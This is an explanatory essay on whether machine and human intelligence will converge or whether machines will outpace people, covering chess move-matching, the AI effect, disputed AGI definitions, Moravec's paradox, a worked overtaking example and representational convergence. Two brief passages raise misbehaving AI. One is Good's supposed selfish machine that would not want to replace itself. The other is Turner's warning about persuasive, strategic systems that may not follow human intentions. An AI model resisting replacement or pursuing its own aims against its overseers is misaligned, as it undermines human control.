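# Will artificial and human intelligence converge, or will machines outpace people and grow apart from them?

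## What "converge" and "diverge" mean, and why the boundary of AI keeps moving

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, following speech or proving theorems. People have compared these machines with themselves since the field began in the 1950s, and they disagree about whether the two will grow closer or further apart. Some expect machines to pass people and keep improving. In their view, machines catch up in one skill after another, people stop counting each matched skill as intelligence, and by the time people lose their last advantage, machines are already far ahead in the other skills. Others expect the two to grow closer, because both learn about the same world, because machines learn from what people write and say, or because people change along with the machines they use.

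Some of this disagreement comes from wording, because "closer" can mean two different things and the line between intelligence and mere computing has moved many times.

### Level and manner

Imagine two chess players with the same rating. One gives up pawns for an early attack, while the other trades pieces and waits for the endgame. Over a season they score equally against each other, yet they often choose different moves from the same position. Now imagine a coach and a pupil she has taught for years. They know the same openings and choose the same move nine times in ten, but when they differ, the pupil's move tends to lose a piece, and the coach wins almost every game.

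The equally rated players match in level, meaning how well someone performs a task. The coach and pupil match in manner, meaning how someone performs it: the cues they rely on, the errors they make, and how their brain or network encodes what they see. A pair can match in level only, manner only, both or neither, and either member can be a machine.

| | Alike in manner | Unlike in manner |
|---|---|---|
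| **Close in level** | A program as strong as a club player that picks the club player's moves | Two equally rated players with different styles |
| **Far apart in level** | The coach and her pupil | A top chess program and a beginner |

Chess researchers measure both the level and the manner of play. They measure level with a rating, which depends on wins and losses, and manner with move-matching accuracy, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines as how often a system correctly predicts the move a human would have made. The neural network Maia is trained on games between people of similar rating to predict their next move rather than the best one. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced Maia, its accuracy ranged from 46% to just over 52%. Its lowest accuracy equalled the highest that any tested version of Stockfish or Leela,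 two programs that play to win, reached at any human skill level.

The gap depends on how strong the human players are. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that Maia matches more than 50% of the moves of fairly weak players, rated 1100, while Stockfish matches around 35%. Among stronger players Maia's lead falls to about five points, because the best humans also find the best engine moves. So level and manner are not fully independent. When a position has only one good move, improvement alone makes players more alike, because everyone who plays well enough must find it, but good players can still differ when there are several. Maia also provides a real example of a coach and pupil, since the version that learned from 1100-rated players later held a rating of 1487 in fast games on the website Lichess. Ratings from different pools are only roughly comparable, but a plausible reason for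 the difference is that a network that plays the most common human move leaves out the blunders particular to each person.

Outside chess, too, systems with high scores can work in different ways. If two systems each classify 90% of a set of pictures correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Only agreement above that figure is evidence that they work in a similar way. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses this idea to define a measure called error consistency, and notes that the few errors of two good systems reveal more about their strategies than the many items both get right.

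Saying that a machine has overtaken us describes its level of performance, while saying that it has become like us describes its manner of working, so both can be true of the same machine. A chess program might improve from beginner to well above the world champion while choosing more and more of the moves that grandmasters choose. It might instead settle at the strength of an average player and play moves that no person would consider. If we compare only level, a machine that starts below people and improves at a steady pace converges on them until it matches them and then diverges, even though its rate of improvement has not changed.

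### The AI effect

People who work on AI have complained for decades that once machines can do a task, others stop calling it a sign of intelligence. This habit is known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field called *Machines Who Think*, described it as a ritual. Each time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple, informal problems, a chorus of critics replied "That's not thinking", as quoted by the weblog Daring Fireball (2016). She thought the cause was social. In a short piece for the website Edge, she wrote that the central issue was the social definition of thinking, not the scientific one, and that the Western intellectuals who drew their identity mainly from their intelligence had grown too old to press the question with conviction. She added that machines do not yet think like Einstein, but that most people don't either.

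In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler says that his actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Most people misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, which turns his remark into a joke about a research field. Tesler was talking about how many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

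Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had a different explanation. He observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as "just computation". If he is right, people would stop calling a machine intelligent once they understood it, even if it didn't threaten their pride.

Chess is the usual example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. According to American Heritage, most people eventually took the win to show only that complex calculation on a large enough scale could handle the game. Critics accepted that Deep Blue played at a champion's level but objected that it relied on brute force and had no genuine understanding.

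Speech recognition was once a core problem of AI. It lost that standing without a famous match or anyone having to argue that the programs were cheating. As the systems became reliable and companies built them into ordinary products, people came to see them as standard engineering.

The Turing test has had a similar fate. In it, a judge exchanges text with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to say which is which. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that the test had been the main yardstick for machine intelligence since 1950, yet the decisive pass by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025 barely made the news.

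### The disputed definitions of general intelligence

By about 2000, "AI" covered chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping malls, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary. A group of researchers planning a book therefore wanted a name for the field's original ambition, and in 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, but Legg did not know that.

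The field has never agreed on what AGI means. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it psychologically, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the standard psychometric theory of human cognition, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts human tests to score machines. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Huxiu lists two more definitions, one based on how efficiently a system learns (François Chollet, who created the ARC tests) and one based on how far it speeds up research (Anthropic).

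Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the psychological definition because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and theirs were uneven. Using a looser definition, the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate.

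The definition of AGI became urgent because, for years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved it, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The charter's wording was too vague to settle whether that had happened. In 2023, the two companies reportedly agreed that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early, according to Fortune (2025).

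Under the 28 October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply.

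The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Huxiu reported that when asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer had any tie to the Microsoft deal and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reported his claim and noted that AGI has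 no accepted definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions anyway, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported. Marcus had co-authored one such definition, in Hendrycks and colleagues.

This is only partly a case of the AI effect. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as a "constantly moving goalpost" whose criteria shift as machines master new tasks. But Musser observes that the boundary is now also under pressure from the leading companies, which are trying to erase it, whereas the field used to redraw it to keep machines and people apart.

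One option is to compare machines with people skill by skill instead of seeking a single verdict. Burnell and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. This produces a skill profile, which shows the system's level on many separate skills relative to people. The profile covers only how well the system performs, because they deliberately leave aside how it gets its results.

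A profile also shows how imprecise the phrase "human-level" is. The human range, from a beginner to the best person alive, is wide in most skills. One reader of the forum post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* took the phrase to mean the average person, and another took it to mean anything from the 10th percentile up. The post points out that no human would qualify if the phrase required being the best at everything. Even the 99th percentile on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties would not be the top of human ability, because, as they concede, no practical sample is likely to contain its full range.

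### Relabelled tasks and lost tasks

The boundary can move because people relabel solved tasks, which only changes how they use a word, or because the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks. That shrinkage depends on what machines can do, and it would continue even if nobody had ever used the word "intelligence". Chess shows both at once, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. In the Microsoft agreement, the standard shifted with no shrinkage to explain it. The test for AGI changed from a phrase in a charter to a sum of money, a panel became the judge, and the whole clause apparently vanished, without either company announcing that a machine had passed.

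We can see shrinkage alone only if the list of tasks stays fixed. The rise from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 is evidence of that kind, since both models were tested on the same ten abilities. It is imperfect because Hendrycks and colleagues drew up their list after both models were out, when they could see where the gaps were.

Some philosophers hold that relabelling can reflect a real conceptual distinction rather than prejudice. For example, people who play chess well can usually do many other things, so before Deep Blue it was reasonable to treat good chess as a sign of wider ability. Deep Blue could do nothing else, so anyone who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that it can be played well without wider ability.

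A remaining niche is a task that people still do better than any machine. If the set of human-only tasks is shrinking, niches are closing faster than new ones open. But we can't conclude anything about niches if people are only relabelling what counts as AI. Even if niches are closing, it is contested whether machines will pass people altogether.

### Moravec's paradox

The standard account of which human abilities machines will take longest to match comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, machines were mastering tasks that people find hard before tasks that people find easy. Moravec wrote that year that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

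His explanation was that natural selection tends to keep improvements, so the longer a skill has existed in animals, the more refined it is. Seeing, moving around and judging other creatures' motives have been evolving for many millions of years, and they feel effortless because they run largely outside awareness. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because it is new to them, not because it is hard in itself. Engineers copying a human skill should therefore expect difficulty roughly in proportion to the skill's age. This argument gives stronger grounds for expecting effortless skills to be hard to build than for expecting effortful ones to be easy.

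If Moravec was right, the early boundary was in the wrong place. Brooks remarked that the founders of AI thought intelligence was whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and symbolic integration, and did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair. On that view, some of the later changes to the boundary corrected a mistake.

Moravec's paradox has a mixed record as a forecast. Recognizing things by sight is one of the oldest skills, yet Scientific American notes that by 2015 a vision model had beaten the estimated human score at classifying objects. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts which problems will be easy or hard for AI, and reads it as a statement about which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Moravec's argument still suggests that humans may keep a lasting lead in movement and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues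 deliberately left both out of their test because they wanted to measure mental ability rather than motor skill or sensors, so a machine could score 100% and still move less skillfully than a toddler.

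## The case that machines will pass people rather than meet them

Suppose movement and touch turn out to be the last skills in which people lead, and engineers one day build a robot that clears a table and loads a dishwasher as well as an adult. By then computers would have been far better than any adult at arithmetic and chess for decades. When the robot matched people in its last weak skill, it would already be well ahead of them in most others, so it would never have been simply equal to people in every skill at once.

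The full argument that machines will overtake people has five premises and a conclusion, which come from different writers.

1. Machines improve faster at some skills than at others, so they reach human level in them at different times.
2. Once machines have mastered a skill, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence.
3. People therefore judge whether machines are "catching up" by the remaining niches, where machines are still behind.
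4. Machines go on improving at the skills they have already mastered, far beyond human level.
5. Sooner or later machines reach human level in the last niche too.
6. Conclusion: when they do, they are far past people in everything else.

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, a post for AI Impacts, argued that if an AI's skills develop independently, many of them will be far past human level by the time it has every human skill. A "human-level" AI built in 2015, for instance, would have been much better than people at arithmetic. She thought the term misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing. We would usually call a machine extremely superhuman if it were at least as skilled as a person in every way.

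The group's definition page, AI Impacts (2014), draws the same conclusion and considers a way around it. We could call a machine human-level when it is competitive with a person overall, with its superhuman talents making up for the skills it lacks. But some machines already meet that standard. A company will pay more for certain machines than for an employee, and in that sense even a microscope might be superhuman. A machine and a person could be worth the same by this measure and have almost nothing in common.

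Whether machines have matched people also depends on what the machines cost. A machine that could do everything a person does, but cost ten billion dollars a year, would match people in ability but not in cost. Grace pointed out that such a machine could arrive years before one that cost an ordinary salary, although people often imagine the two arriving together.

Today's systems are uneven. At a conference in October 2026, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, called AI capabilities "spiky", NDTV reported. He said that OpenAI's internal models had recently solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades, after a few hours' work, and that such systems were already in many ways superintelligent in mathematics but could still fall short on common sense. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites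 findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. This unevenness is good evidence for the first premise but no evidence for the fifth, because we would see a spiky profile whether the weak skills were improving or stuck.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a typical adult scores 100 in each of four skills. A machine starts at 400 in arithmetic, 100 in chess, 25 in essay writing and 6.25 in housework, though nobody could really score housework this precisely. Each of the machine's scores doubles every year. After two years, its scores are 1,600, 400, 100 and 25. After four years, it matches the adult's 100 in housework, and its other scores are 6,400, 1,600 and 400.

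Suppose someone drops a skill from the list as soon as the machine scores 100 on it. At the start she is following essays, where the machine scores 25, and housework, where it scores 6.25. Two years later only housework is left, at 25. When housework reaches 100 in the fourth year, the machine seems to her to have only just caught up, because she never saw it score above 100 on a skill she was still following. The premises about relabelling describe how the overtaking looks to people.

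The final scores don't depend on the speed of progress. Housework starts at one sixty-fourth of the arithmetic score, so if both grow by the same factor, arithmetic will be at 6,400 when housework reaches 100. If the scores tripled each year instead of doubling, housework would reach 100 after about two and a half years, and the other three skills would again be at 6,400, 1,600 and 400.

The size of the machine's lead depends heavily on how its skills grow, though. Suppose each skill gained the same number of points a year instead of multiplying. By the time housework had gained the 93.75 points it needs to reach human level, the other skills would have gained as many and would stand at about 494, 194 and 119. The machine would still be ahead in all three, but only modestly in essays. For many real skills it isn't clear which kind of growth applies, or even what it would mean to be twice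 as good.

Using the typical adult's score of 100 as the benchmark matters less. People read "human-level" differently, as the first section described, and someone might compare the machine with the best person alive. If that person scored 200 in every skill, each crossing would come a year later, and the machine's leads would be the same multiples of the human score.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the rest stay as they were.

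| Scores after four years | Arithmetic | Chess | Essays | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 6,400 | 1,600 | 400 | 100 |
| No skill can go above 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| All four skills start at 6.25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Housework never improves | 6,400 | 1,600 | 400 | 6.25 |

If the ceiling is 110, arithmetic has to start there instead of at 400, and the machine ends up slightly ahead of people everywhere and then stops improving. It has technically overtaken them, but two competent colleagues can easily differ by a tenth, and most people would say that the machine had converged on us.

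If all four skills start level, the machine matches the typical adult on all of them at once, but only briefly, because a year later it scores 200 on each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station", in a talk quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*. In his account, researchers reach chimpanzee-level AI after many years of hard work, and the level of a village idiot after many more. Moments later, AI is beyond Ed Witten, a celebrated physicist.

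Bostrom and Grace both deny that AI progress will pause at human level, but for different reasons. Grace argues that machines will reach human level in different skills at different times, so they will at no point equal people across the board. Bostrom argues that nothing about human level would make progress pause there. His argument ranks all minds on a single scale of intelligence, which the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls mythical, while Grace's doesn't need such a scale. A later section covers measurements of how long machines take to cross the human range.

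If the machine never improves at housework, it will never overtake people in every skill. After ten years it would score 409,600 in arithmetic, 102,400 in chess, 25,600 in essays and still 6.25 in housework. People would always be better at housework, but the two profiles would grow less alike every year, so they would not converge.

A niche where machines improve slowly has a different effect from one where they are stuck. If housework doubles every four years while everything else still doubles annually, it takes 16 years to reach 100, and by then essays have passed 1.6 million. Optimists about human skills may therefore be right that people will keep their lead in some ability for a long time, but this can support the case for overtaking. The longer machines take to match people in the last niche, the further ahead they will be elsewhere by then, provided they still have room to improve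 there.

Machines will be far ahead of people overall when they match them in the last remaining skill only if machines can exceed human ability, their skills mature at different times, and they keep improving in the last area where people lead. Few people dispute the second condition, but the other two are less certain.

### How much room there is above people

The general argument that machines will pass people is that there is no particular reason for progress to stop at the human level. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, wrote that no natural law makes humans as intelligent as they could be, and that he saw no principle that would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any person alive. That is reasonable, but the absence of a known barrier is weak evidence that machines will pass people at any particular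 skill.

Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, found that how far machines can surpass people varies enormously by skill. The processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. As in Moravec's paradox, the task is new to brains rather than hard in itself, and we use their vast machinery to handle single digits. The machines' lead is smaller in chess. Deep Blue needed 480 specially designed chips to win its match with Kasparov, and even then it won only two games, drew three and lost one. A laptop running Stockfish would now beat any human player, but it can't play a lifetime of human chess in a second. Newman's explanation is that chess rewards a feel for complex patterns, which brains are fairly good at, as well as exact calculation, which they are bad at.

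If he is right, machines should have their largest leads in the skills people are worst at, which tend to be the ones machines mastered first. The skills they master last would be those that suit us best, and there they may have much less room to surpass us. The four-skill example ignores this by letting every score double forever. A more realistic version would give each skill its own ceiling, perhaps quite a low one for housework.

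Some tasks have a limit on how well they can be done. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no machine can do better than draw against a careful child. Newman considered whether harder work might have similar limits. Science might depend on experiments whose results nobody can predict, so that even a planet-sized AI would have to proceed one experiment at a time, as we do. Or leaps of insight might become exponentially harder as they get longer, and then no machine would ever outthink Einstein by as much as a supersonic jet outpaces Usain Bolt.

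He called this coherent but saw no evidence for it. Evolution did not select people for running research programmes, and the rare achievements of someone like Einstein suggest to him that even greater ability is possible. The Einstein point seems weaker than the one about evolution. It shows only that someone can be far more capable than most scientists, and history would look the same if the ceiling were just above Einstein.

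The Nobel-winning physicist Wilczek (2019) argued in *Ecology of Intelligence* that hardware gives machines room to surpass people. Machines can find and correct their own errors, take in huge amounts of information at once, and gain a new sense when someone plugs in a part, such as an ultraviolet camera. They don't need sleep and they don't die. They are also much faster. He said a transistor performs about 10 billion operations a second, while the brain can distinguish about 40 still images a second in a film.

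Wilczek put the difference in speed at a factor of a billion or more, though his own figures give 250 million. His comparison also favours the machine, because it sets one electronic component against a person's whole visual system. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that a single neuron can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. On that basis, electronic components are still about ten million times faster than neurons. But speed only improves skill where more calculation leads to better answers, as it does in chess but not in tic-tac-toe.

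Moravec also argued that people have to learn a skill one at a time, whereas engineers can train one machine and copy what it learned into any number of others. In 1998, for example, developers spent months or years training speech programs, but each customer's copy came fully trained. So once one machine matches people in the last area where they still lead, every machine with enough memory can have that skill almost immediately.

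Wilczek thought machines had the headroom to overtake people, but he rejected the conclusion many people draw that this will happen soon. Brains are compact and repair themselves, and evolution has fitted their senses closely to the world. He thought engineers could see how to match these strengths, but they could not match the way brains grow and connect. A unit on a chip has perhaps a hundred connections while a neuron has thousands, and nothing in existing engineering resembles the multiplication of living cells. He therefore expected the crossover to take "decades, if not centuries", with many kinds of intelligence living side by side in the meantime. He did not doubt that it was possible, since he takes the mind to be made of ordinary matter, which engineers could in principle reproduce.

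### Whether the last niche will close

Moravec compared the closing of the niches to a flood. In his landscape of human competence, arithmetic and rote memorization are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Computing power is the rising water. It covered the lowlands in the mid-twentieth century, putting human calculators out of work, and had reached the foothills by 1998. At that rate, he wrote, it would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

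The flood image illustrates the overtaking argument, because the water over the lowlands is already deep when the highest peak goes under. But the image can mislead. Height stands for how hard a task is for machines, so depth shows how long ago they mastered it, not whether they have kept improving. Machines mastered tic-tac-toe long ago, for example, and have not become any better at it since.

Moravec based his prediction that machines would keep gaining abilities on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Robot vision programs need about 1,000 million instructions a second (1,000 MIPS) to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, and he expected cheap machines to have that much in the 2020s. He used the same reasoning to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. From 1960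 to 1990 most researchers worked on machines of about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect, and progress picked up once they got faster ones.

Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, which had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a human brain, and roughly equalled Kasparov. That result fits the estimate if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called this plausible but gave no independent reason for the number, so the check adds little support. The estimate also assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina. Even if it is correct, it shows only that a lack of computing power won't stop machines from taking the last niche. Someone still has to find the right program or the right way to train one.

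In February 2025 Newman wrote that nobody would ask an AI to raise a child or run a company, and he gave two readings of the progress so far, without knowing which was correct. On the first, a single invention (the transformer, the network design behind large language models) had given machines one large jump in judgement, which companies had been exploiting at increasing scale ever since. Progress might then stall, and it could be many years before another breakthrough let machines raise children or plan corporate strategy. On the second, judgement itself was improving, and machines would soon surpass people at these tasks as they had at chess. Turner leaned towards the second reading in October 2026. He told NDTV's audience that systems would get better at strategic thinking if people gave them tasks like running a company, and that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

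The mathematician Irving John Good gave a different reason to expect machines to overtake people in the areas where people still do better. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) gives the better-known version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

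The famous version supports the case less than people tend to assume, because it starts with a machine that already far surpasses everyone at everything intellectual. It describes what would happen after machines overtake people but gives no reason to think they will. The 1959 version is more useful here because it requires a machine to be good enough at only one skill, designing machines. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI…*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly defines seed AI as any AI that can program well enough to set off a process of self-improvement. Such a system might not have to be generally intelligent at the start.

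In the four-skill example, an explosion that sped up every skill by the same factor would produce the same fourth-year scores sooner. An explosion matters mainly if housework is stuck. If machines that are superhuman at engineering can work out how to build good hands, robots might be able to do work that human engineers had failed for decades to automate. But if designing better machines itself depends on slow physical work that robots can't yet do, the explosion would have to wait until robots could do the kind of work it was supposed to make possible.

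Good (1962) considered the objection that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one, and replied that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one of them or several would be a matter of definition. This supports the overtaking argument, though he probably did not intend it to, because it means the four skills need not belong to a single machine. If the best chess program, the best essay writer and the best household robot can work together, people have to be compared with the best machine in each skill, and they keep a niche only where none of these machines can fill it.

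In the remarks collected online as *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. The missed date does not refute his reasoning, which sets no timetable, but it shows that the reasoning is little help in predicting when such a machine will be built.

If people always remain better than machines at something, defenders of the overtaking argument can still reply that it may not matter much. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies as human-level, and *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* points out that an AI could be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. Turner picked out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the skills to watch in a system that might not reliably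 follow human intentions. It may well be true that machines could become very powerful without surpassing people at everything, but this reply gives up the original conclusion, because Grace's argument was about what happens when people are no longer better at anything.

### What the AI effect can and cannot show

People who argue that machines will overtake us often start with the AI effect. Chess was thought to require intelligence until a computer won, and they predict the same for the abilities we take pride in now. But as the first section explained, this relabelling doesn't by itself show that the number of tasks only people can do is shrinking.

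The worked example shows this when we compare its original version with the one in which housework never improves. After two years, the history of relabelling is the same in both. People have struck arithmetic, chess and essays off the list of things that take intelligence, perhaps with the same excuses each time. Yet in the original version machines will match people at everything within two more years, while in the other they never will. To tell the two apart, we would have to look at the housework scores, which are 25 in the original and 6.25 in the other.

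The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar distinction in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024. He said that whether AI will surpass people at all tasks is logically distinct from whether it will ever "truly think", so someone could answer yes to one and no to the other. He added that people constantly confuse the two questions, to his "lifelong chagrin".

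People's reasons for relabelling machines' achievements as something other than intelligence also support this case, because most of them have little to do with how well machines perform. Moravec recalled that the first computers looked intelligent to the public, who called them "giant brains". He thought the impression faded partly because the machines were so stupid at everything else, and partly because people do arithmetic in small, visible steps on paper, which makes it look mechanical. Newman thinks we say that a chess program isn't "really thinking" because it doesn't play the way we do, just as an airplane is faster than Usain Bolt but isn't "really running". Someone can accept this explanation, which concerns how machines do things rather than how well, and still expect them to win at everything.

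The defenders can reasonably reply that, even if the word proves nothing, people usually moved the boundary because a machine had just done what they said it couldn't. In Aaronson's telling, chess was the pinnacle of human strategic insight until Deep Blue won, then Go was the infinitely deeper game until a program beat its champion too, and then the sceptics wanted to see a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics often chose these tests in advance, expecting machines to fail them, which makes the record of machine successes more persuasive than a list that enthusiasts put together afterwards.

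The record of tasks that machines have mastered is still biased. It leaves out the tasks that people stopped mentioning because no machine was making progress on them, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of human skills machines have matched or how quickly they are matching the rest. The AI effect does explain why someone might fail to notice the lead that machines have built up, and the defenders can fairly use it for that.

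Aaronson's own thesis makes a better test because it doesn't mention intelligence. He claimed that it is only a matter of years before AI of the current kind matches or beats the best human performance at any game or contest that meets three conditions. The rules must be suitably objective, the AI must be able to have enough examples of play, and nobody can have built the contest specifically to tell humans from machines. He admitted that the thesis contains several weasel phrases but called it falsifiable. It is, because if the best humans still outperformed AI after decades at a contest that met his conditions, that would count heavily against it.

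He also cautioned that objective contests might not cover everything we care about. This leaves a gap in the overtaking argument in the areas where people are likely to keep an advantage longest. Newman noticed that the tasks people still did better were increasingly ones that are hard to measure, and suspected that this was because tasks that are easier to measure are easier to automate. In tasks with no agreed score, such as bringing up a child, it will be hard to prove that people still lead, and there may be no agreement on when machines caught up, if they do.

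## The case that learning the same world makes minds alike

The overtaking argument is about how capable machines become, and machines that surpass people could still think in similar ways. People who expect this similarity usually reason that there is only one world to learn. Two surveyors who map the same island with different instruments may start with quite different sketches, but their maps have to agree as they take more measurements because they are measuring the same coastline.

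### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows. A network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text are both learning about the same world, so they should encode it more and more alike as they improve.

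A network encodes each input as a pattern of internal activity, or representation, which is a long list of numbers. We can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one represents similarly. If both give a lighthouse a representation close to a harbour's and far from a sandwich's, they match in that respect, even if their numbers differ. We can't compare the lists number by number, because they can differ in length and the fifth number in one needn't correspond to the fifth in the other.

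Huh and colleagues prove that the agreement would be complete in an idealized world. The learner in their proof is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not. It does best when the similarity it assigns to two things equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. Suppose cups appear in 10% of scenes, kettles in 5% and both in 2%. By chance, both would appear in 0.5% of scenes. They appear together four times as often, so their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. A second learner trained on perfect descriptions of the same scenes would count the same co-occurrences and arrive at the same similarity.

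The proof requires each observation to correspond to exactly one event, with nothing lost, and real captions leave out a great deal. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". They give one real example, colour, that comes close to meeting the proof's requirement. They estimated how similar colours are to one another, first from which colours occur together in small photographs and then from language models trained only on text. Both sets of estimates roughly matched how people perceive colours.

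### Why there might be few good solutions

The paper proposes three causes of convergence. The most important is that a network with many tasks has few workable ways to do them all. A network that only has to tell day from night could use the average brightness of a picture, the colour of the sky or whether the street lamps are on. If it also has to name animals, judge distances and spot wet roads, brightness alone isn't enough, and fewer ways of encoding the picture work for every task. This is similar to the first section's chess positions with only one good move.

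The next cause is network size. Small networks may be unable to reach the best encoding and end up with different compromises, while larger ones can all reach it. But large networks can also represent needlessly complicated solutions, so Huh and colleagues add a third cause, a bias in training towards simple solutions, which they think gets stronger as networks grow.

The argument from hard tasks is older than the hypothesis. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call it contravariance, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) sets it out. The harder a network's task, the fewer solutions there are, and the more likely any two of them are to resemble each other in important respects. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why artificial networks had come to resemble parts of the brain without being designed to.

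They left "harder" and "fewer" informal. *Contravariance Theory* makes them precise and proves that, for networks with two common types of artificial neuron, a simple linear conversion turns the internal activity of one minimal solution into that of another. A network with plenty of spare capacity can solve the same task in a roundabout, non-minimal way, so the theorem applies to it only if something like the simplicity bias prevents this.

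Fewer possible solutions also doesn't mean only one. A hard task might cut a million possible solutions to a thousand, and those thousand could still differ a lot. The argument applies only to systems that face the same tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a program for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common, since each can use shortcuts that are useless for anything else.

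The philosopher Andy Clark has a different reason for expecting likeness, one specific to humans. He argues that machines trained on human data will come to resemble us, because that data is a very selective sample of the world. People photograph faces and sunsets much more often than the undersides of tables, and they write about whatever they find surprising, funny or unfair. A network that predicts such data well has to learn what people notice and care about as well as how the world works.

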